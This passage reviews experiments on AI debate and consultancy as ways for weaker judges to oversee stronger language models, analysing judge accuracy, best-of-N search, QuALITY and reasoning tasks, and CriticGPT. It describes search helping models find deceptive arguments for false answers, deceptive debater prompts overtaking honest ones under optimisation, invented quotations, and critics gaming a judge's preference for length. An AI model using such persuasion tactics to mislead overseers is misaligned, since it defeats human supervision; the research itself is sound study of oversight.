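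Khan and colleagues later tested two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 using best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo using best-of-16 (rated −60), and compared them with GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 (rated 141). These ratings are averages over the three model judges, with Claude 2.1's single drafts set at zero. Human judges were less accurate with either lower-rated debater than in any of the GPT-4 trials, which agrees with the results from model judges.

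But judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models find different things persuasive. The debaters also differed more in which model they used than in how much search they did, since the lowest-rated debater chose among as many drafts as the highest-rated one.

### Consultants with no opponent

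In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as Khan and colleagues increased N. The consultants persuaded the judge more often, and those with false answers gained more from the search than those with true ones. At best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right only 54% of the time.

Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training. A model trained on human feedback already argues well for true answers and badly for false ones, so search improves its arguments for false answers more, by letting it explore deceptive ones. In a debate, an opponent that has read the same story can expose those deceptive arguments, whereas in a consultancy the judge has to find the right question to ask.

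Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge agreed too readily with whoever was speaking. It sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In their own experiments, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time before they had trained it or trained the consultants to persuade it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $t$ be how often the judge believes a consultant with the true answer, and $f$ how often it believes one with the false answer. Judge accuracy is then

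$$\frac{t+(1-f)}{2},$$

and the judge's overall rate of agreement is $A=(t+f)/2$. Since $t$ cannot exceed 1, a judge with an agreement rate of at least one half can have an accuracy of at most $1.5-A$. A judge that agrees 90% of the time can therefore be right at most 60% of the time, however good the consultants' evidence is. Once $t$ is close to 1, the only way for consultants to win more often is for $f$ to rise, and then accuracy must fall. A debate has no such ceiling, because the judge cannot agree with both sides.

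The objection makes falling accuracy weaker evidence that search discovers new ways to deceive. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge to be less agreeable and better calibrated, its accuracy showed no clear trend as consultants became more persuasive, though it rose as debaters became more persuasive. The objection does not make consultancy a good method, since real supervisors may also be credulous.

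Part of debate's lead over consultancy also comes from the judge reading a case for each answer. In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge scored 68% with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with debate.

### GPT-4 debaters before search

A few months earlier, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had found no benefit from debates between language models on the same kind of question. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4 without any search, and their judges were people. The judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, a difference that chance could easily explain. With human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, the judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

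GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. On a scale of one to five, judges gave it 1.6 for engaging with the opponent's arguments and gave the human debaters 2.5.

Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the false answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could easily recognize GPT-4's clumsy lies but were left with some doubt when it was honest. Human consultants with false answers fooled the judges 40% of the time. Consultancy therefore looked as good as debate partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges.

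Prompting is a more likely cause than search of the difference between this 78% and the 88% that Khan and colleagues obtained with human judges. In their first human trial, which also used GPT-4 without search, debate scored at least 86% and beat consultancy. Michael and colleagues say they may not have optimised GPT-4's instructions enough. Khan and colleagues revised theirs repeatedly and found that some changes, such as having the debater plan privately before writing, raised its rating considerably. The studies also used different judges, and Michael and colleagues let theirs end a debate at any point, with a small penalty for each extra round.

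### Replications and searches over prompts

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, by Fleming, is a small replication of the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. It ran the original code on 40 questions for about $60, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and one draft per argument. The judge was right 40% of the time on its own, 82.5% with debate and 85% when it could read the story. This shows that debate can bring a large improvement without search. The debate figure is higher than the 76% reported for best-of-16, but with only 40 questions it has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the difference does not show that debate works better without search.

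Fleming's consultancy results also illustrate the ceiling on agreement. The judge believed 39 of the 40 consultants with true answers and 27 of the 40 with false ones. The judge was therefore correct in 52 of 80 cases, or 65%, although the post gives the average as 57.5% because of an arithmetic error. Since $t$ was already 97.5% with a single draft, more search could hardly help the honest consultants, but it could still help the dishonest ones.

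In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) searched over a debater's instructions instead of its arguments. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of a Qwen 2.5 model used the prompts to debate each other over QuALITY stories. The researchers then discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. After 20 generations, the prompts' average rating was about 130 points higher than that of prompts a model had written in one batch without competition.

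More persuasive prompts were again associated with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89 on questions that the search had not used. But Reedi and colleagues measured this on ten questions with their smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. They also included a family of deliberately inept prompts, made by reversing the selection so that the worst survived. Such prompts can produce a strong correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy have little relationship among the good ones.

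In one run with 100 questions, rational prompts led for most of the search, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone for this reason. A shorter search would have missed the change, so the success of best-of-16 may not hold under heavier optimisation.

A second version of the search rewarded pairs of prompts that helped the judge find the true answer. On new questions, prompts chosen for persuasiveness often did as well as or better than those chosen for accuracy, which tended to overfit, especially when the search used as few as three questions. This suggests that persuasion can be a useful target on hidden-text tasks when known answers are scarce. The study has no consultancy condition, so it does not show how much this result depends on having an opponent.

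### How far the result extends

When Khan and colleagues released their paper, some readers objected that it claimed too much. One wanted the abstract to say that debate had helped on one dataset, where the debaters knew more than the judges but were otherwise similar to them, and wanted the main text to mention the tentative failures on other tasks. The researchers agreed that hidden-text questions are a narrow domain and promised to add caveats. They said they had tried to keep the abstract accurate and short, and pointed out that an appendix describes the failures. The abstract of the conference version limits the claim to QuALITY.

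The title did not change, although another reader had asked for "led" in place of "leads" because people who work on policy may read only the title and think the result always holds. The reader who had criticised the abstract defended the title, since a title can't include every qualification.

Khan and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they write that their debaters surpass the judge only in access to information, and that their results depend on debaters being able to show the judge verified evidence. When they showed the judge the arguments without the quotations, accuracy fell, because a debater defending the false answer could invent its own version of the story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, likewise describes the judge in these experiments as "artificially limited".

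Later work supports the narrower reading. Arnesen and colleagues note that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues obtained similar results on reading comprehension but not on other kinds of tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also describes a mixed record, with null results especially common when nothing is hidden from the judge.

A judge may need help even when nothing is hidden, because the subject is unfamiliar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words, without any search or training. The judges chose a claim before and after the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken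 view of the topic.

Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. That is still only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and far below the 88% on QuALITY. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, although the change was not statistically significant.

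Model judges gave mixed results. In the version without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models answered most of the questions correctly before the debates, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had started at chance on the QuALITY stories. When a judge already knows most of the answers, debate can correct fewer mistakes, and persuasive arguments for the false side can mislead the judge on more questions.

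## Debates over maths, science and logic

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on both hidden-text and reasoning-gap tasks in one study. They also ran debates with and without best-of-N, keeping everything else the same. This tests whether search helps judges find the truth more directly than the study by Khan and colleagues, which did not report how N alone affects the judge's accuracy.

### Nine tasks and four judges

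The study turns nine existing datasets into questions with two possible answers and samples 128 questions from each. Three are hidden-text tasks: QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the debaters can read an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five are reasoning-gap tasks: GPQA without the explanation, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). The ninth, MMMU, has questions about images that both the debaters and the judge can see.

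For most tasks the false answer is a wrong option picked at random, which a judge can often reject more easily than the tempting answers that Khan and colleagues chose. In the maths task, both answers are short computer programs, and the false one returns the wrong number. In the logic task, the false answer is the correct chain of reasoning with its statements negated. In both tasks, an honest debater can therefore point to a specific mistake.

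Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters and used best-of-4 in each of three rounds. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without any article.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Reasoning-gap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
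| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference to its accuracy on them (p = 0.11). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, and the researchers count anything below 0.05 as significant.

On the reasoning-gap tasks, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues put most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro is as strong as the debaters. With those two judges, debate brought a small benefit or none. The researchers suspect this is partly because the models get far more practice in training at answering questions than at judging debates. Debate did beat consultancy, a weak baseline, on these tasks.

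Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also reanalysed the transcripts as if one debater had chosen its own side, by selecting the debater whose assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have given. On reasoning-gap tasks that answer was correct 84% of the time. A judge paired with a single consultant accepted wrong choices about as readily as right ones. In debate the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but it also rejected more of the right ones. Because right choices are so much more common, accuracy on wrong choices must rise by 26 points to offset a 5-point fall on right ones. Debate can therefore expose many more false answers without raising average accuracy.

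### From one draft to four

Judge accuracy did not fall substantially when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut the number of drafts from four to one. They also found no consistent benefit from best-of-4 across task types. They call this "a mildly negative sign for debate as a training protocol", because best-of-N is supposed to stand in for training. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect either.

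A separate experiment measured the persuasiveness of five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro with one draft each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 matches drawn equally from the datasets. According to the preprint, best-of-4 appeared to raise the debater's Elo rating without significantly raising accuracy, as would happen if search helped both sides about equally. In the conference version, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues keep the result on accuracy but omit the remark about Elo. The evidence for a higher rating may be weak. If 512 is the total for all ten pairs of debaters, each pair met about 50 times, and a win rate based on 50 matches has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

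On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, though the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. On reasoning-gap tasks, the five debaters differed less in both rating and judge accuracy, so any correlation would be hard to detect. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that the judge depends less on the debaters when it can examine the problem itself.

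All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the true answer, especially on reasoning-gap tasks. On those tasks, however, the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating, and on hidden-text tasks it grew only slightly. Khan and colleagues' case for stronger debaters depends on that growth. A constant advantage could come from the judge alone, since a judge who already leans towards the right answer will favour whoever defends it.

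### Seven debaters on grade-school maths

A small replication also found no link between persuasiveness and accuracy when nothing was hidden from the judge. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K questions, with supporting proofs, and paired them with the correct answers. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated each other in a single-turn round-robin. Four models judged the debates: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

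The replication varied the debater model but not N, so it does not test best-of-N. Most of its debaters and judges came from model families other than Gemini, which makes the weak correlation in the larger study seem less likely to be specific to Gemini models.

It also suggests that persuasiveness depends partly on how closely a debater resembles the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with a copy of itself, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues similarly noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. A debater that gains rating points by writing in a style the judge prefers does not necessarily make the judge more accurate.

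Some of the same researchers later gave the debaters a different advantage over the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), some of the models debating GSM8K questions could use tools. The first debate results were promising, but the experiments, which the paper calls "small and demonstrative", used 100 questions and only one judge, GPT-4o mini.

### Why four drafts might not help

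The simplest explanation for the missing gain is that four drafts are too few. Even if search helps the true side more, best-of-4 may add very little accuracy. Suppose the true side starts 200 Elo points ahead, for an accuracy of 76%, and best-of-4 adds 80 points to the true side and 60 to the false side. The lead grows to 220 points and accuracy rises to 78%. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a gain. For accuracies near 75%, the difference between two independent sets of 640 debates, one for each reasoning-gap question, has a standard error of about 2.4 points. For the 384 hidden-text questions, it is about 3.1 points. Reusing the same questions in both conditions reduces these errors somewhat, but probably not enough to detect a two-point gain. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from best-of-4 but provides little evidence about best-of-16.

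The selector, Gemini 1.5 Pro, may also have chosen arguments that suited itself rather than the weaker judges, which could have reduced the benefit for those judges. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the judges, and it judged the matches in the Elo experiment. A mismatch between selector and judge therefore cannot explain why best-of-4 seemed to make the debater more persuasive there without significantly improving accuracy.

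The judge may also have known most of the answers already. Let $a$ be its accuracy alone, $g$ the probability that a debate corrects a wrong verdict and $h$ the probability that a debate overturns a right one. Accuracy after the debate is

$$a+(1-a)g-ah,$$

so debate helps only if

$$\frac{g}{h}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Debate helps a judge who is guessing if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects, $g$, is larger than the share of right verdicts it overturns, $h$. For a judge who is right 90% of the time, $g$ must be more than nine times $h$. This could explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone on the reasoning-gap tasks. Khan and colleagues had also found no advantage over answering alone on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, but there too the judge and the debaters were the same model.

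Finally, the debaters may have had no decisive fact to reveal, as a contradicting quotation from a story would be.

These last two explanations fit the small benefit of debate on reasoning-gap tasks, but the data cannot separate them because the judge sees everything the debaters see on every such task. Neither fully explains the best-of-4 result. On hidden-text tasks, the judge lacked the article and the debaters had passages to quote, yet choosing from four drafts did not consistently help there either. The two versions of GPQA could be used to test this further, since they share the same source questions but only one gives the debaters a hidden explanation. If a larger N raised accuracy only on that version, the lack of a decisive fact would be a much better explanation for the result on the other version.

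The strongest judge's mistakes suggest another limit on what search can do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, twelve on logic and twelve from TruthfulQA. The judge's own reasoning caused eleven of the logic errors. Of the TruthfulQA errors, six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer, two came from inattention, one from faulty logic and one from a question that nobody could settle without outside information. Only three of the 24 errors came from poor debating by the honest side, the fault that best-of-N is best suited to repair. If the judge was wrong on 20% of questions and one in eight of its errors had this cause, eliminating those errors would raise accuracy by just 2.5 points.

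### A critic who knows more than the judge

Two studies from 2026 examine more closely when debate helps a weaker judge. Both used prompted debaters and describe no search over arguments, so their results are about debate itself, not best-of-N.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate on 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from example grids. A proposer presents a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the proposer, may agree with it. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy condition has no critic. It is a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned answers because the proposer always defends its own solution.

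The study scores judges by macro-F1. The judge labels each solution "correct" or "incorrect", and each label has an F1 score, which combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label and what share of the solutions deserving the label it finds. Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so a judge cannot score well by approving nearly everything. The last column below shows how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the solution for itself.

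| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

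The first three gains are statistically significant. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the study cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

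*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of a useful criticism from a programming task. The program had to construct a rooted tree with $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The proposer's program rejected a request only if $s<n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which occurs when every other point is attached directly to the root. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge traced $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that no such tree exists because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

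In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when $n=0$, but still lost. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for $n=0$, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The refutation was already in the transcript, so another draft would have helped only if it had made the judge trace the program.

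The same study also tested whether debate helps less when the judge does well without it. The researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model. The judge's macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but with debate it barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This supports the idea that capable judges gain less from debate, at least on this code task. A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gain. When the researchers gave the original judge a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the advantage of debate fell to 7.3 points.

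Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings, which agrees with the earlier finding that one round works as well as three. Later speeches may help when the debaters are trained. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy on new problems.

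### Judges who begin with a belief

Carro and colleagues found that debates about little-known technologies raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that most model judges gained little. GPT-5.2 was the only model judge to improve significantly when the researchers had not given it a belief beforehand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o started with accuracies between 86% and 93% and showed no significant change. By the formula above, a judge that starts at 86% improves only if debates correct its wrong verdicts at more than six times the rate they overturn its right ones.

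Prior knowledge does not explain every failure. Three small open models became less accurate after reading the debates, though only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. The weakest judge in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' study, also a Gemma model, had done worse with debate on reasoning-gap tasks. Apparently, a judge can know enough to answer a question but not enough to evaluate a debate about it between two capable models.

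Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give the model judges a correct or mistaken view of each topic, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but it did not help Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude started with a mistaken view, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its mistaken answer may have been following the first instruction.

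The human result also needs caution. Of the 92 judges, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy to 50% on average, so about half of the 16-point gain could have occurred without anyone learning from the arguments. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it had no such room to improve. Accuracy after debate was about one and a half standard errors above chance, which is encouraging but not strong evidence that the debates led people to the truth.

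Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. This would fit the poor results of both the weakest judges and those closest to the debaters. They call the interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and people differ from language models in more than ability.

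## Whether search found refutations or better presentation

A debater that chooses among sixteen drafts might win more often because it finds the line in the story that contradicts its opponent. It might also win by showing the judge more of the story, or by writing more convincingly, which can help a false answer as much as a true one. Separating these explanations requires examining the arguments themselves, and most of that evidence is in the appendices to Khan and colleagues' paper.

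### More text from the story

Khan and colleagues counted the quotations in debates between copies of the same model. For every base model they examined, debaters using best-of-N or critique-and-refine gave more verified quotations on average than the same model without search. Weaker debaters repeated quotations more often and sometimes invented them.

Some of this increase may occur without better reading of the story. The selector can see which quotations the software has verified, and if it responds to these marks, it will favour drafts with more verified quotations, regardless of what is quoted. The count also doesn't distinguish a line that contradicts the opponent from one that merely fits the debater's own answer. In the story of the captain, the two quarrels with the navigator would count as two verified quotations and the sentence about the fuel tanks as one.

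Quotations help the judge. Khan and colleagues compared ordinary debates with debates in which GPT-4-Turbo, using best-of-16, could only quote or only argue. The judge was least accurate with argument alone and much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so on balance the debaters' arguments helped the false side. The researchers kept the arguments because debates with both are more natural for people to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on the quotations.

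Search may therefore raise accuracy by showing the judge more of the story, so that the judge notices what fits and what doesn't. But the debaters used best-of-16 in all three conditions, so the comparison shows what the judge finds useful without isolating what search added. Repeating the comparison with one draft per turn would show whether the gain from search comes from the quotations or the prose around them.

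### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament to measure how much GPT-4-Turbo favours long arguments as a judge. The six debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, had targets of 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and ratings rose with the word target. The researchers had already seen this problem with critique-and-refine, which made arguments much longer as debaters added the critic's suggestions. The revised arguments won more often, but it was unclear whether they were better.

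Limiting arguments to between 70 and 150 words reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since the longest permitted argument is still more than twice as long as the shortest. Debaters using critique-and-refine still tended to write more than the others, so length may explain part of their small gain in persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to 100 words, so length probably doesn't explain most of the effect of best-of-N on that model. Human judges may be less sensitive to length. In one human trial, debaters wrote either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words per argument, and judge accuracy stayed within the range of the other trials.

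Stronger optimisation can exploit this bias much further. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but the researchers note that it can also leave too little room to explain a real fault clearly.

### Later rounds

Debaters can respond to each other only from the second round on, so if those responses were what helped the judge, accuracy should rise with the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues tested this with best-of-16 debaters and up to six rounds. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate with many rounds as with few, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. Likewise, compared with a debate, Arnesen and colleagues' judge did almost as well with two consultants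 who had not seen each other's arguments.

These results count against the value of rebuttals, but a debater can also refute an answer in the opening argument. Both debaters know both answers from the start, so Bob could open by quoting the sentence about the fuel tanks. A one-round debate can therefore contain a decisive refutation of the false answer, and lacks only a response to the opponent's specific argument for it.

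Khan and colleagues suspect that accuracy stays flat because the false side becomes more persuasive in later rounds. But their selector, GPT-4-Turbo, scores drafts for the false answer lower and drafts for the true answer higher as the rounds go on, which suggests the opposite. These scores may still be compatible with their explanation, because the selector reads a dummy reply in the current round while the judge reads a real one. Higher scores also might not change any verdicts if they come mostly from debates the judge already gets right.

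People seem to make more use of later rounds. No judge in the survey said they usually decided after the first round. In Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters, 33% of the wrong verdicts came from ending the debate too early. The judge had either read only one round or just switched answers, which left the debaters no chance to refute the judge's final reasoning.

### What the selector threw away

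Khan and colleagues found a wider spread of scores among drafts for a false answer. This suggests that best-of-N works partly by discarding weak drafts and keeping arguments that the debater would often have produced anyway.

If search did only that, it should help the false side more than the true side, as it did in consultancy. The tournament results don't rule this out for debate, because the true side's growing advantage reflects differences between models as well as search.

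The spread on the true side may also be narrower partly because scores crowd near 100%, so it doesn't mean the true side's drafts were equally good. If a draft with a decisive refutation scores 99.9% and one that only sounds plausible scores 99.5%, the selector has only a 0.4-point difference to separate them, when recognising a refutation matters most.

### The wrong verdicts

In the main human trial, 161 of the judges' 953 verdicts were wrong. For each wrong verdict, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled the causes. The published percentages imply that about 57 of the wrong verdicts came from debates and the rest from consultancies. The table lists the most common causes.

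| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The correct debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% | – |
| The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the transcript or overlooked key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The story only implied the correct answer | 14% | 4% |
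| The judge could not extract key evidence from a consultant with a false answer | – | 74% |
| The judge believed such a consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

Poor choice of quotations contributed to about 38 of the 57 errors in debates, even though the debaters used best-of-16. They missed decisive lines in the story and repeated quotations from earlier rounds when they could have introduced new evidence.

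The missed lines are the most direct sign that search failed to find some refutations. The researchers started from the story rather than the debaters' output, so they could see that a refutation existed and that a judge would have understood it. Accuracy figures and quotation counts cannot establish either point. If better quotations had corrected all these errors, judge accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 96%.

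Human debaters miss evidence too. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. So the difficulty seems to come partly from searching a long story, not just from a weakness of language models.

The researchers assigned the labels by hand, knowing the right answer, and a decisive line is easier to recognise in hindsight. One error can have several causes, so the percentages for debates add up to well over 100%. Poor quotations and inadequate replies could overlap completely or not at all, so between 67% and 93% of the errors involved at least one of them. The 57 errors came from at most 47 questions, so some questions account for more than one. The researchers also examined only wrong verdicts. If correct debaters chose poor quotations just as often when judges decided correctly,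 those choices would explain less than the table suggests.

The most important gap is still the discarded drafts, which Khan and colleagues did not examine. A debater writes 48 drafts over three rounds. If each draft had an independent 5% chance of including the line, all 48 would miss it only

$$0.95^{48}\approx 8.5\%$$

of the time. A line absent from every draft is therefore probably one that the debater very rarely quotes. But the selector may also have discarded the line, since it has not read the story and cannot tell that one verified quotation is more decisive than another unless the draft explains why. Checking would be cheap, since the software that verifies quotations could also search saved drafts for the missing line.

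### Debaters trained to be honest

The true side might also win because honesty training makes its opponent argue weakly or concede. On other datasets, such as MMLU's exam questions, Khan and colleagues could not prevent concessions by changing the prompts. Even on QuALITY, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

Honesty training doesn't explain as well why the true side's advantage grew with the debaters' strength. If the training made models argue the false side weakly, search should help that side more and shrink the advantage. However, if the more capable models in the tournament had also received more effective honesty training, the advantage would grow across models even if search did nothing to increase it.

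In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another without search, arguing both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own views.

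The researchers then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments in which one model had argued both for and against its own view on the same question. GPT-5 usually preferred the argument against the model's own view. It rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opposing side. Models can evidently write well for positions they don't hold, so poor writing probably doesn't explain why those positions lose.

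The judge's own opinions may explain part of the loss. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, Haiku judged each question 24 times and gave the same answer about 85% of the time, even though the debaters kept changing. If Haiku shares most of the debaters' views, the side a model believes in is usually the one Haiku already favoured.

Carro and colleagues take the higher ratings as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But their study is only loosely connected to Khan's experiments, because a moral dilemma usually has reasonable arguments on both sides, while a false answer about a story may have no reasonable argument for it. The dilemmas also have no correct answers, so the study cannot measure judge accuracy.

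Human debaters are a better test of the honesty explanation. In Michael and colleagues' study, participants competed on a leaderboard for each role, including the dishonest debater, and had no training that made them concede. Their judges were still right in 84% of debates. Debate can therefore favour the truth when both sides are trying to win, though the study doesn't show how much honesty training contributed to the results with language models.

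### Searching for faults in code

Programs allow a more direct test of whether search finds real faults, because researchers can plant a bug and check whether a critique identifies it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model they trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. Contractors then rated critiques of the programs while able to see the description of the bug.

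Each critique consists of quoted pieces of the program with a comment on each. The search builds it up one comment at a time:

1. The software forces the critic to begin a quotation, so that it has to find something to criticise, and the critic writes four versions.
2. A reward model trained on the contractors' ratings keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these in four ways, and the reward model again keeps the best two. After four rounds of writing, the search has produced 28 critiques.
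4. From all 28, the search selects the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$R(c)+\lambda\,h(c),$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward model's score and $h(c)$ is the number of quoted passages. A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. The four settings that the researchers used gave averages of two to five quoted passages.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Changing $\lambda$ let the researchers adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic. Training also mattered, because the same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more complete but never made them as precise as CriticGPT's.

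One of the published examples shows both effects. A program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It then added other complaints and overstated their seriousness.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, and found about as many real problems.

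Finding more bugs did not lead to better verdicts on hard problems. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a competition problem, one right and one wrong, and 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution, without search. The researchers, however, had sampled many solutions to find ones that worked. They suspect this imbalance explains the result, but did little to test whether more search by the critic would correct it.

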